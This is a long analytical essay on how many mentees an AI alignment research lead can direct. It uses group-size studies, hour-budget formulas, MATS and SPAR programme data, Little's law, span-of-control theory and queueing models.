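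The best group size also depended on a trainee's goals. Chemists and physicists who graduated in the early 1990s were more likely to go on to train a few people if they came from a small group, but coming from a big group improved their chances of training more than about five. Survivors from big groups were overrepresented among the most cited 5%, though that advantage had roughly halved in chemistry and physics over the previous decades.

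Xing and colleagues think the mentor's attention explains both results. Mentors who published a lot had fewer surviving mentees, which makes sense if they had less time to supervise. In big groups, the mentees who survived had written more papers with the mentor during training than those who dropped out. In small groups there was no noticeable difference, perhaps because the mentor's time was more evenly shared. Roberta Sinatra, a co-author, said in the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) that competition for the mentor's time may be the cause.

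This seems plausible to me as far as it goes, but

 joint papers are an ambiguous sign of attention. A mentor with twelve trainees may write papers with the three who already look likely to succeed, and those three might have succeeded anyway. Xing and colleagues tried to deal with such problems by comparing mentees who were alike in other ways, such as the mentor's publications and career stage and the mentee's own early output. Coming from a big group remained the strongest predictor of dropping out. But a mentee's early output may itself depend on the group, so matching on it could hide part of the effect, and matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as whether a trainee ever wanted an academic career.

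A mentor with more trainees can produce more survivors even if each trainee's chance of surviving is lower. If three trainees each have a 61% chance, a mentor can expect 1.8 of them to survive. Six trainees at 33% would give 2.0, so doubling the group barely increases the number of future mentors and adds nearly three people who leave. Twelve trainees at 33% would give about four survivors, more than twice as many as the group of three. A field short of leads might accept the lower survival rate, but a trainee would have good reason to prefer the smaller group.

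Other studies of mentoring are less directly relevant to the ratio. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, used records of 114,666 mathematicians to compare how many people each mentor trained with how many those people trained in turn. They found that mathematicians who trained more people also did better on other measures of academic success. However, they counted trainees over a whole career, so the result is weak evidence about how many to take at once. A mathematician who had one student at a time for forty years could have the same total as one who had eight at a time for five years.

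Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied life scientists who had one mentor for their doctorate and another as postdocs. According to Xing and colleagues' summary, the postdoctoral mentor mattered more than the doctoral one for whether someone stayed in academia. Most alignment fellows will also have other mentors before or after the fellowship, which should limit the harm one overstretched lead can do.

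Some research defines "team size" as the number of authors on a paper, which differs from the number of people a lead directs. Tay (2026), in *Huge career analysis finds keys to productivity*, lists team size among the best predictors of how much a researcher will publish later. Yet *Larger teams in academic research worsen career prospects, study finds* (2024) describes research linking larger teams to worse careers for people with new doctorates. The economist Donna Ginther, who worked on that research, suggests in Horizons' *Research teams* that outsiders can't tell who did what on a large team, or who is ready for independent work as a result. That would matter for an alignment programme that puts four mentees on one paper, even if their lead had no one else to direct. Giving each mentee a separate paper would avoid this problem, but the lead would have more projects to follow.

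### Carrying the results over to alignment

The most obvious difference between the biology groups and alignment mentoring is how fast people publish. Each additional PhD student in a British biology group was associated with about 1.5 more papers over five years, or 0.1 every four months. More than 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from a four-month fellowship. Even if three fellows shared every paper, that would be about 0.2 papers each, twice the biology students' rate. An alignment lead working alone may also publish faster than a biologist. Since neither the lead's rate nor the mentees' is known, there is no particular reason to expect a lead to produce as many papers as five mentees.

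A short programme also gives mentees less time to make up for the help they need early on. A doctoral student may need a lot of help in the first year and make up for it in the third, and the figure of 1.5 papers averages over both. A mentee who leaves after twelve weeks may go just as the help starts to produce results. Many of the MATS mentors who had hoped to advance their own research in ten weeks were disappointed, as one would expect if mentees need a lot of help at the start. The extension phase should improve matters for those who stay.

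Supervising laboratory biology also differs from supervising alignment research. A biologist can spend weeks growing cells or repeating a procedure before there is a result to discuss, while many alignment experiments finish within a day. As an invented example, if each biology student had one question a week that needed the head's judgement and each alignment mentee had four, a head with six students would face six questions a week and a lead with six mentees would face twenty-four. Mentees doing empirical work do seem likely to need a lead's judgement more often, so a lead could run out of time with a group that the head of a biology lab could manage comfortably.

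Large university groups usually contain people who can supervise. The average group in Cook's data had two postdocs for every three PhD students, and groups with more students tended to have more postdocs. The head of a twelve-member group therefore probably didn't direct all twelve alone. Some of the researchers behind the survival results belong to NERDS, a fairly big group whose members say it has several mentors, none of them too busy. An alignment lead with eight mentees and no colleagues who can supervise isn't really comparable to the heads of the larger groups in Cook's data. If every member were a PhD student, the head would count for between six and seven members instead of five.

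Stronger leads also attract more people, which probably makes large groups look better than they are. *Why it pays to join a big research group* (Hiscott, 2022) reports on a study of why scientists at leading universities publish more. According to the study, they have the money to form larger groups, and prestige, funding and publications then reinforce one another. Suppose each extra member adds 1 unit of output, and a strong lead would produce 8 units alone and a weaker one 5. If the strong lead has six members and the weaker one three, their groups produce 14 and 8 units. The difference of 6 units makes each of the three additional members appear to add 2. A weaker lead who took on three more people expecting to gain 6 units would gain 3.

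Alignment programmes have the same problem with their own records. MATS gave more scholars to mentors whom its advisers and former scholars rated highly, so good results from its larger groups may reflect better mentors. A programme could run a fairer test by finding mentors who all wanted one more scholar, assigning the last few places among them by lottery, and comparing the results of all their scholars. Collecting enough cases would take several cohorts but require no extra places.

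The survival results are even harder to apply to alignment fellows. Xing's definition counts a physicist who left to do excellent research at a company as having dropped out, and it would count most fellows who took jobs at AI labs the same way. The definition of a group also transfers poorly. A lead who takes two new fellows in each of three cohorts a year would train sixty people in ten years. A professor with six doctoral students at a time, each staying five years, would train twelve. The lead would count as having a group five times as large, despite directing only two new fellows at a time to the professor's six students.

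The risk to mentees who get little of the lead's attention seems the finding most likely to carry over to alignment research. MATS's analysis of its alumni also suggests this, but the size of the effect in a twelve-week programme is unknown. These studies give a lead who mainly wants papers little reason not to take a sixth or even an eighth mentee, provided the mentees can work fairly independently. A lead who wants to train future leads has some reason to stop earlier, though the studies don't show whether to stop at three or five.

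None of these researchers recorded how many hours the head of a group spent with each member. Xing and colleagues had to use joint papers as a proxy, but a mentor's name can appear on a paper after a year of weekly meetings or after one careful reading of the draft.

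## Counting the lead's hours over a short programme

A lead can work out an upper limit on mentees before meeting any of them, by estimating how many hours each will take in a week. The estimate needs five figures:

- *H*, the hours a week the lead has for mentoring of any kind
- *G*, the hours a week that go to meetings of the whole group
- *m*, the length in hours of one project's weekly meeting
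- *k*, the number of mentees on each project
- *s*, the hours a week each mentee takes outside meetings, mostly for messages and drafts

A project meeting serves *k* people, so each mentee takes *m*/*k* hours of meetings and *s* hours of everything else. With *n* mentees, the lead's week comes to *G* + *n*(*m*/*k* + *s*), which can't be more than *H*. The largest possible *n* is therefore

*n* = (*H* − *G*) / (*m*/*k* + *s*)

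and the lead should round it down.

A researcher with a full-time job at an AI lab might have four hours a week for mentoring. One hour goes to a meeting of the whole group. Each mentee has a separate project and needs a one-hour individual meeting, plus fifteen minutes for messages and fifteen for drafts. Over twelve weeks, the time for drafts adds up to three hours per mentee, enough to read a paper twice. The researcher can therefore direct at most (4 − 1)/(1 + 0.5) = 2 mentees. A lead with twelve hours a week and the same habits can direct seven, since (12 − 1)/1.5 = 7.3. Three times the hours allow more than three times the mentees because the group meeting takes one hour however many mentees attend.

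These limits are sensitive to small habits. A lead who forgets the details of experiments between meetings, as Ethan Perez does, might need fifteen minutes to review the notes before each one. That raises *m* to 1.25 and lowers the limits to one and six. One mentor in the summer 2026 MATS programme told applicants that daily updates on Slack were very useful. If reading and answering them takes ten minutes each working day, messages take fifty minutes a week instead of fifteen, and the limits become one and five.

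The formula treats all mentees alike and doesn't account for how often they get stuck, which depends a good deal on the research. It also gives a maximum, and the workable ratio may be lower.

### Hours in real streams

In autumn 2026, several MATS streams offered the programme's minimum of an hour a week by default, with replies on Slack within a day. Two biosecurity streams offered a meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the minimum is an hour a week, and two to three hours is not uncommon.

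Other mentors add time with the whole group. According to MATS, the default for Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, was an hour alone with each scholar in summer 2026 and a two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators might join. Alex Turner meets each of his scholars for about 45 minutes and has lunch with the whole team once a week.

The table applies the formula to these arrangements, using an assumed half hour per mentee outside meetings and counting Turner's lunch as a one-hour group meeting.

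| Weekly meetings | Lead's hours per mentee | Group hours | Limit with 4 hours | Limit with 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour each (MATS minimum) | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Two hours each (ARC) | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Three hours each (ARC) | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| One hour each and a two-hour group meeting (Demski) | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 45 minutes each and a team lunch (Turner) | 1.25 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

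With the same twelve hours, one lead could take eight mentees and another only three, depending on how much time each mentee needs. ARC's work, for example, is mathematical, and it may be hard to check an argument properly in less than two hours. A programme that expects every lead to take four mentees is asking some leads for twice as much time as others.

The formula can give unrealistically high limits when mentees meet as a group. Arthur Conmy's stream has an hour a week of scheduled group meetings. If a lead with twelve hours held one such meeting and no others, *m* would be zero and the limit would be 11/0.5, or 22 mentees, each with less than three minutes of meeting time. Conmy told applicants that he fairly often arranges extra meetings with individual scholars, helps with obstacles between meetings and enjoys being pretty involved in projects, so his *s* must be well above half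 an hour. A lead should decide how much discussion each project needs before using the formula to work out how many projects will fit.

SPAR mentors have a wider choice of hours. In spring 2026 SPAR asked them for two to ten hours a week. For an earlier round it expected two to twelve, depending on how many mentees they took and how closely they wanted to supervise. Two hours is just enough for one average SPAR team of 3.9 people, since a one-hour project meeting plus fifteen minutes for each person comes to 1.98 hours. That leaves no time for a second project, and fifteen minutes each is probably reasonable only because SPAR mentees work part-time.

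The formula also fits what prospective mentors have asked for. Applicants to mentor for MATS in winter 2024–25 wanted an average of 2.6 scholars. At an hour and a half a week per scholar, that comes to 3.9 hours, about what someone with a full-time research job might be able to spare. The applicants may not have reasoned this way, and some would have planned longer meetings with fewer people.

### Eight mentees in one evening

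Neel Nanda supervises eight mentees in far fewer hours than most leads would need. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he meets each pair of MATS scholars for an hour and a half a week about their shared project. Four pairs take six hours, which he called about one evening a week.

The paired meetings take six hours a week, not counting messages and drafts. Spending half an hour a week on these for each of the eight mentees would bring the total to ten hours, and fifteen minutes would bring it to eight. Nanda deliberately limits this time. He often doesn't read his scholars' code and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. Pairing saves even more time, since eight separate meetings of the same length would take twelve hours. Each scholar still meets with him for an hour and a half a week, which is more than the MATS minimum, but this takes only 45 minutes of his time per scholar.

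Nanda can work this way partly because of how he chooses people. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) says that about 32 candidates in one cohort would join a five-week online exploration phase from February 2 to March 6, and about eight would go on to twelve weeks of research in June. For the previous cohort, which used the same format, applicants first spent about twelve hours on a research problem they chose and sent Nanda a write-up. The exploration phase began with three part-time weeks of preparation, followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs, which was the main basis for his choice of eight.

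How much time Nanda spends on this isn't public, but a rough guess shows why it could be worthwhile. Suppose he spends an hour on each of the 32 candidates during the five weeks, which is four hours for each person he keeps. If he can then pick people who need half an hour less of his time each week, he saves six hours on each of them over twelve weeks, and more if they stay longer. A lead who wanted two mentees would benefit less, because they could invite only eight candidates but would need almost as long to design the exercise and prepare the talks.

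Selection also adds to Nanda's work beyond directing eight mentees. The exploration phase for summer 2026 fell entirely within the previous cohort's research phase, which ran from January 5 to March 27, so he was due to assess 32 candidates while directing four pairs. After the selection for summer 2025, he also helped eight to ten of the candidates he hadn't chosen write papers based on their sprint projects, at least as many people as he had formally taken on. Other leads benefit from this work. Conmy, for example, planned to interview sprint participants whom Nanda couldn't take.

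A lead who matches Nanda's eight mentees and six hours of meetings, but picks people from application forms, will probably need more hours than Nanda does.

### Why mentees report more hours than leads spend

The best survey of mentoring hours comes from the winter 2023–24 MATS cohort. Scholars told Rocket and colleagues that their mentors spent a median of 2.0 hours a week communicating with them. The average was 3.0 because some scholars got much more time than the median. Both figures are well above the one hour that MATS promises. In an earlier account, Rocket and colleagues wrote that mentors often had one or two hours a week to talk with scholars about technical matters, so the survey figures are at or above the top of that range.

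Multiplying these figures by the number of scholars would overstate how long mentors spent, because scholars who share a meeting each report all of it. Nanda's eight mentees would report an hour and a half each, or twelve hours in total, for six hours of his time. If Demski had three scholars, each would report three hours of meetings a week, or nine in total, but he would spend only five.

In the terms of the formula, a mentee who reports everything reports

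*G* + *m* + *s*

while the lead's time per mentee is

*G*/*n* + *m*/*k* + *s*.

The two are equal only when the lead has no group meeting and every mentee has a separate project.

With 63 scholars, 23 mentors and three hours a week per scholar, the average mentor in that cohort would have spent 8.2 hours a week with scholars if no scholars shared a meeting. If scholars shared two of every three hours with one other scholar, the average would have been 5.5 hours. Rocket and colleagues didn't report how much of the time scholars shared, so the average could be anything up to 8.2 hours.

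Other errors undercount the mentors' hours. A scholar who has two mentors in the same one-hour meeting may report one hour, although the mentors spent two between them. Scholars also don't see the time a mentor spends reading a draft alone, preparing for a meeting or thinking about the project, and the word "communicating" would exclude most of it anyway. In a stream with large group meetings, these omissions are probably smaller than the double counting, but perhaps not in one where everyone has a separate project.

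A programme that wants to know its leads' hours should ask the leads. It should also ask mentees how much contact they had, which matters more to them than how efficiently the lead provided it. The survey should ask about shared and individual time separately, because an hour shared with five other people is worth less than an hour alone with the lead.

### What one more mentee costs

So far *H* has been fixed, but most leads can find another hour by taking it from something else. For mentors in the same cohort, one more scholar would usually have taken time from their own projects (95%) and less often from their other scholars (20%). When Rocket and colleagues asked these mentors how they would have spent the winter without mentoring, 74% said that mentoring had taken time from the same projects they worked on outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they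 couldn't fit in during the programme.

At an hour and a half a week, one mentee takes only 18 hours of the lead's time over twelve weeks and does 480 hours of research. Seven mentees take 126 hours, more than three working weeks, not counting group meetings. A lead who would otherwise have written a good paper in that time should count the loss of that paper as well as the hours.

The formula matters most for the 20%, the leads for whom *H* was closest to fixed. The lead in the earlier example, with twelve hours, a one-hour group meeting and seven mentees, would need thirteen hours in total to take on an eighth. If the lead won't go above twelve, the eleven hours left after the group meeting give each mentee 1.375 hours instead of 1.5, a loss of seven and a half minutes.

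Few leads would turn down a promising applicant to save seven and a half minutes, and the same reasoning applies to the ninth, tenth and eleventh mentees. But if project meetings stay at an hour, all the lost time comes out of messages and drafts, and with eleven mentees there is no time left for either. A lead who considers each new mentee separately can reach this point through decisions that each looked reasonable.

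The survey can't show how common this is, because mentors were predicting what they would give up, not recording it. Only a few had reached the maximum they had asked for, and two had gone above it. Their answers would be the most useful, but Rocket and colleagues didn't report them separately.

### Costs that a lead pays once

Each mentee takes more of a lead's time per week in a short programme, because choosing people and getting them started takes about as long for twelve weeks as for a year. Suppose a lead who wants three mentees spends eight hours reading applications, six hours on interviews and two hours introducing each mentee to the project. The total is twenty hours, which averages 1.7 hours a week over twelve weeks or 0.4 over a year. For the lab researcher with four hours a week, that is equivalent to about 40% of all mentoring time over twelve weeks, or about 10% over a year.

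Twenty hours is an invented but plausible figure. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. At the lower rate, a mentor who took two scholars would have had about 77 applicants, and reading each application for fifteen minutes would have taken 19 hours. At the higher rate, the mentor would have had six applicants and an hour and a half of reading. MATS paid an outside company to test applicants' programming, but could afford tests for only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to go through the applications themselves to decide whom to test. One mentor, who knew an applicant personally, scored everyone in a spreadsheet to be fair and found that it took a lot of time for little benefit.

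MATS has since taken over more of this work. It first reviewed applications centrally for its Summer 2026 cohort. It cut about 2,200 applicants to about 600 before the streams reviewed anyone, then made about 120 offers. But each of the 600 could apply to several streams, and mentors still had to rank their own applicants. MATS says mentors in the current round often hold interviews and set work tests as well.

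The timing may be more of a problem than the total. Mentors chose fellows for winter 2027 from October to early November 2026, during the autumn programme, which ran from September 28 to December 4. If fourteen of the twenty hours fall in five of those weeks, selection takes 2.8 hours a week. A lab researcher who mentored in both cohorts and had four hours a week would have had 1.2 hours left for the autumn fellows, less than one fellow needs. Such a lead should find extra hours for that month or get someone else to read the applications.

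### Twelve meetings

A lead who meets a mentee weekly has about ten useful chances to correct a project's course in a twelve-week programme, and about eight in a ten-week one. Fellows may spend the first week trying out projects, as in the MATS megastream, and Demski aims to settle on a topic by week two. In the last week, it is too late to act on most advice about direction. If the lead misses two of the ten useful meetings because of a conference, the mentee loses a fifth of those chances.

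A mentee who takes a wrong turn just after a meeting may not find out for a week. In a twelve-week programme, that is 40 of 480 hours, or about 8%, compared with 2% of a year. Three such weeks would use up a quarter of a fellowship, while a doctoral student can lose a week this way several times without much harm.

Meeting every two weeks instead of every week would halve *m* to 0.5 and raise the twelve-hour lead's limit from seven mentees to eleven. But each mentee would then have only six meetings in the programme, the first perhaps before the project was settled and the last too late to change anything. The formula doesn't account for this because it only counts hours.

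A lead who needs to save time should probably shorten meetings before making them less frequent. The biosecurity mentor who planned half an hour every Monday and Thursday would have spent the same time as in one weekly hour, but the fellow would have had twice as many chances to change direction and never waited more than four days. However, half an hour may be too short to go through a confusing result, and the lead has to recall the project twice a week. Prompt replies to messages can partly replace frequent meetings, at least for questions the mentee knows to ask.

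Drafts cause a different problem because they arrive together. The estimate of seven mentees for the twelve-hour lead spreads three hours of reading per mentee evenly over twelve weeks. If all the drafts come in the last two weeks, the lead needs 9.75 hours a week for the first ten weeks and 20.25 hours a week for the last two. The average is still 11.5, but the lead will either work far more than planned or read badly when careful reading matters most. One scholar in the winter 2023–24 cohort described meeting a mentor for only 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last two or three weeks, with almost no help on Slack. The scholar didn't explain why in the survey comment, but a lead with several projects ending at once could easily do the same.

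Staggering the drafts helps. A lead can ask two mentees for a full draft in week eight and two more in week nine. The earlier drafts will be less polished, but there will still be time to run a missing experiment. If the programme has an extension phase, the lead can also put off much of the writing until then. In its review of the extension that followed the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that almost all the scholars had wanted to stay because ten weeks had given them momentum but left them far from publishable results. About three quarters of them then published a paper, a blog post, code or something similar.

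### When cohorts overlap

If a mentee continues for 26 weeks after a twelve-week programme, twenty hours of selection and introduction average about half an hour a week over the whole period, instead of 1.7 hours. The mentee also already knows the project and how the lead thinks. But continuing mentees still need some of the lead's time, and a lead who takes new people in every cohort will be directing new and continuing mentees at once.

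A lead who takes three new mentees for twelve weeks in each of the three yearly MATS cohorts provides 3 × 3 × 12 = 108 mentee-weeks a year, or an average of 108 / 52 = 2.1 mentees at a time. If two of every three stay for another six months, they add 3 × 2 × 26 = 156 mentee-weeks, and the average rises to 5.1.

This is an example of Little's law, a result from the study of queues. The average number of people in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. With nine mentees a year staying 29 weeks on average, the lead has an average of 5.1 at a time. The load has more than doubled because people stay longer, even though the lead hasn't accepted anyone extra.

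The average also hides a peak. If the cohorts start at even intervals and each extension follows directly after the main programme, the lead has

- seven mentees for the first three weeks or so of each term, when two people from the cohort before last are still finishing
- five until the term ends
- four until the next term starts.

The peak therefore comes just when the new mentees need most help with choosing a project and getting started.

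Continuing mentees should need less time than new ones. The MATS review found that mentors were less engaged during the extension, though it gave no figure for their hours. Suppose a continuing mentee takes 45 minutes a week, half the time a new one takes. At the peak, three new mentees take 4.5 hours a week, four continuing ones take 3, and the group meeting takes 1. Introducing the new mentees to their projects adds about 2 hours a week for the first three weeks, which brings the weekly total to about 10.5 hours.

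So the lead with twelve hours, who could direct seven mentees in a single cohort, can take only about three in every cohort. Taking four, with three staying on each time, would require more than fourteen hours at the start of each term. The lab researcher with four hours could take one new mentee per cohort if each stayed on, but would have no time left for introductions.

Nanda has had this problem in practice. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he takes another eight scholars every six months or so. He had about sixteen at the time because he isn't very good at getting people to move on, which he called "kind of an issue". If sixteen was typical, Little's law implies that his scholars stayed about a year, four times as long as the research phase. At an hour and a half per pair, sixteen scholars would take twelve hours of meetings a week, twice the length of his planned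 evening, unless the older pairs met him less often.

A lead can avoid much of this by sitting out some cohorts. Taking three new mentees once a year, with two staying on for six months, gives an average of 1.7 mentees at a time and a peak of three. Doing it twice a year, six months apart, gives an average of 3.4 and a peak of five. The lead could also agree an end date with each continuing mentee at the start of the extension, which is probably easier than asking someone to leave midway through a second paper.

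## How unclear research direction changes the number

The number of mentees a lead can direct depends on how often they bring the lead decisions they cannot make well alone, even after asking colleagues or an AI model, and how long each decision takes. Both usually increase when nobody is sure where the research is going. Two mentees with the same weekly meeting can therefore need very different amounts of the lead's time. For example, one may know which experiment to run next and just want a result checked, while the other has spent three days wondering whether the project is worth doing.

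Early management writers paid little attention to either and looked for one limit that would suit almost every manager.

### The search for a fixed limit

In 1933 the management consultant V. A. Graicunas tried to show mathematically why a manager should have few subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone. He also deals with Dick in front of Harry and with Harry in front of Dick, since people behave differently in company, and he has to remember what each thinks of the other. That makes six relationships. With *n* subordinates, the total is

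*n* × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1)

which gives 100 for five subordinates, 222 for six and 1,080 for eight.

*Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted the argument, which ends with a limit of five subordinates and preferably four. That limit comes from an assumption Graicunas made, not from the formula. He assumed that a manager could keep track of at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups of them, which are exactly the formula's results for four people. If he had assumed 30 and 186, the same method would have given six.

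Graicunas also made an exception for subordinates whose work doesn't overlap. The general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with each other. Lyndall Urwick, one of the book's editors, included this exception in his own rule, which limits a manager to five or six subordinates whose work interlocks. Most alignment fellows work on a project alone or with a few others, so a lead with eight fellows has far fewer than 1,080 relationships to manage.

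Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, objected to setting a fixed limit on how many people one manager should supervise. Other writers had proposed three, five and even eleven, and none had explained why. He also argued that an equally plausible rule, that decisions should pass through as few levels of management as possible, leads to the opposite advice. His example was a small health department whose eleven employees all reported to the health officer. A consultant could recommend adding a chief inspector and a head nurse to relieve the officer of detail. If the department already had those two posts, another consultant could recommend abolishing them because approvals took too long and some of the best-trained staff were busy with administration. Knowing that the number should be small isn't enough to decide between the two recommendations.

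The number of people one manager directs varies widely with the work. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, cite Joan Woodward's study of British industrial firms, where the median chief executive had six direct subordinates but first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50. Their own data on 678 Texas school districts show 13.8 teachers for each administrator, but only 2.4 school-level administrators for each one in the central office. In the mathematical model in *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy*, the span that minimises the combined cost of wages and late decisions also grows towards the bottom of the hierarchy.

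Alignment mentees are at the bottom of a very short hierarchy, but their work is much less routine than a factory worker's. Luther Gulick, Urwick's co-editor, suggested in 1937 that a manager can supervise fewer people when their work is varied and when the organisation is unstable, partly because new workers need more supervision. A fellowship brings in new people every few months to do work that nobody has done before, so Gulick's reasoning supports giving each lead few mentees, though it doesn't establish how many.

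### How often and how long

The economist Luis Garicano published a more useful model in 2000. Workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest up to a manager, who spends a fixed amount of time on each, whether or not the manager knows the answer. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves it with probability *q*, and the manager needs a fraction *h* of a day for each problem that comes up. With *n* workers, the manager spends *nh*(1 − *q*) of each day on their problems. That can't be more than the whole day, so the largest possible span is

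*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *q*))

A small difference in workers' ability can therefore double the number a manager can supervise. Workers who solve 90% of their problems pass half as many to their manager as workers who solve 80%.

A research lead can use the same reasoning with quantities that are easier to estimate. The number of mentees a lead can direct is the time the lead has for questions divided by the time each mentee's questions take. Suppose a full-time mentee has a question every 20 working hours, or two a week. If each question takes the lead 45 minutes, including time to recall the project, the mentee needs an hour and a half a week. A lead with six hours a week for questions can then direct at most four such mentees. If each mentee has a question every 40 hours instead, the limit is eight.

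| Working hours between questions | 20 minutes each | 45 minutes each | 90 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 40 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 80 | 36 | 16 | 8 |

The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic, because the lead also has to read every mentee's drafts and know each mentee well enough to write a reference. But the table shows how much more of a lead's time an unclear project can take. A mentee who knows the goal might ask every 40 hours whether a result is convincing, and get an answer in 45 minutes. If the goal itself is in doubt, the mentee might ask every 20 hours, and each conversation might take 90 minutes because it has to return to what the project is for. The limit then falls from eight mentees to two.

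Garicano assumes that a problem takes up the manager's time even if the manager can't answer it. This also fits research, because the lead often doesn't know the answer when a direction is unclear. If each conversation has a 50% chance of settling a question, and the mentee comes back until it is settled, the average question takes two conversations and the limit on mentees halves again.

The model is a good way to keep track of the factors involved, but it has had limited testing. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's 2014 survey of the research that grew out of the model, describes the empirical part as nascent. The model was also designed for firms, which can train their workers for years, while mentees in a fellowship have only about three months to learn.

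### Waiting for an answer

The limit of four assumes that questions arrive evenly spaced, but two mentees may get stuck on the same morning, followed by two days without questions. Engineers have long studied a similar problem, in which one mechanic repairs several machines that break down at random. They call it a finite-source queue because the jobs come from a fixed number of machines, and a machine waiting for repair can't break down again.

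Suppose the lead spreads the six hours for questions evenly over a 40-hour week. At 45 minutes each, the lead can answer eight questions a week, or one every five working hours. A lone mentee therefore waits five hours on average for an answer. With more mentees, a new question may have to wait behind others. If the timing of questions and the length of the conversations are random in the way that queueing models usually assume, a new question finds, on average, as many others outstanding as there would be in a group with one fewer mentee. The wait can then be worked out by adding mentees one at a time:

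- One mentee works for 20 hours and waits for 5, so there are 5/25 = 0.2 questions outstanding on average.
- With two mentees, the wait is 5 × 1.2 = 6 hours, and the average number outstanding is 2 × 6/26 = 0.46.
- With three, the wait is 5 × 1.46 = 7.3 hours, and the number outstanding is 3 × 7.3/27.3 = 0.80.
- With four, the wait is 5 × 1.80 = 9 hours.

| Mentees | Hours from question to answer | Share of the week spent waiting | Research hours a week, all mentees |
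|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 20% | 32 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 23% | 62 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 27% | 88 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 31% | 110 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 41% | 141 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 52% | 155 |

With four mentees, the supposed limit, each waits nearly twice as long as a lone mentee would. Mentees don't ask new questions while they wait, so questions take up only about 4.1 of the lead's six hours a week, and the lead may not notice the delay.

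The last column helps show whether another mentee is worthwhile. The fourth mentee does about 27.5 hours of research a week, but the other three lose about five hours between them, so the group gains 22. The gain doesn't drop sharply at four, and a lead with no better use for an applicant might reasonably take a fifth. The eighth does 19 hours, but the others lose 14, so the group gains only five hours a week, and the lead has another mentee's references to write and drafts to read.

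If questions come up every 40 hours instead, eight mentees wait about 12 hours for each answer but lose 24% of the week. These independent mentees wait longer for each answer than the group of four does, but they lose less time overall because they ask less often.

These figures assume that mentees do nothing useful while they wait for an answer. That is often too pessimistic, since a mentee waiting for advice on a graph can start the next experiment or write up the last one. The assumption is more realistic when a mentee has asked whether to continue the project, because most of their other work depends on the answer. The figures also assume that the lead answers questions throughout the week. If the lead takes questions only at a weekly meeting, mentees wait an average of 20 working hours for an answer, even if the lead has only one mentee.

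### Whether uncertain work needs more of a supervisor

This arithmetic assumes that unclear work produces more questions for the person in charge. Van De Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, studied a related question in 197 work units of a large American employment agency. They measured how much each unit relied on rules and plans, on contact with supervisors and colleagues, and on meetings, and compared this with the unit's size, the uncertainty of its tasks and how much its members depended on each other. Units with more uncertain tasks relied less on rules and plans, and made up for it mainly by talking to colleagues and holding meetings, and less by going to the supervisor.

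Communication also increased when people depended more on each other's work, which is the result Daft and Lengel (1986) take from the study. They list several other studies that linked a task's uncertainty to the amount or kind of information people exchange. Van de Ven and Delbecq had already found, in 120 work units of an employment agency, that a unit's structure varied with how difficult and variable its tasks were.

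So uncertain work seems to need more conversation, but not necessarily with the lead. Staff in an employment office can ask experienced colleagues. In a fellowship, a mentee's peers may be just as new and just as unsure what makes a good project, so more questions probably reach the lead. Mentees who work near experienced researchers, as fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) do, might be able to ask them instead.

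More contact doesn't guarantee more research, either. In *Coordination and Output Attainment in Work Units Performing Non-routine Tasks* (1985), Cheng and Miller compared academic research units in Austria, Belgium, Hungary and Poland, and found that the effect of coordination on a unit's output depended on where the unit got the information it needed. A second weekly meeting may help a mentee who lacks the lead's knowledge of the field, but do little for one who is waiting for an experiment to finish.

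### Five research areas at MATS

If leads can direct more mentees when the research is clearer, the number of mentees per lead should differ between areas of alignment research. MATS published the numbers of mentors and scholars in five areas for winter 2024–25. "Agency" covers how ideal agents would behave and cooperate, and how an AI system could learn human values. "Oversight and control" covers supervising models and limiting the harm they could do, and "evaluations" covers testing what models can do or tend to do.

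| Area | Applied to mentor | Accepted as mentors | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |

The split between the top three areas and the bottom two fits the model. Interpretability, control and evaluations are mostly experimental, so a mentee can often settle a doubt by running an experiment. Someone working on the theory of agents may spend weeks on a definition before finding that they can't prove anything useful with it, and a governance researcher can't easily test whether a policy would work. Both would need the lead's judgement more often, or for longer.

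The order within the top three fits less well. Evaluations probably have the most clearly defined tasks of any area, because the researcher is building a test and can see whether it runs, yet interpretability had the higher ratio. One large stream could explain this. If one of the seven interpretability mentors had eight scholars, as Neel Nanda usually does, the other six would have averaged 1.7, the same as in agency.

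The way MATS chose its mentors may also explain much of the pattern. It accepted 29% of the people who applied to mentor in interpretability, compared with 61% in oversight and control. Advisers' ratings also affected how many scholars each mentor got, so the interpretability mentors who passed this stricter selection could have had more scholars for that reason alone. Six of the twelve advisers worked on interpretability and only one on agent foundations, although MATS tried to correct for this imbalance by giving specialists' ratings more weight in neglected areas.

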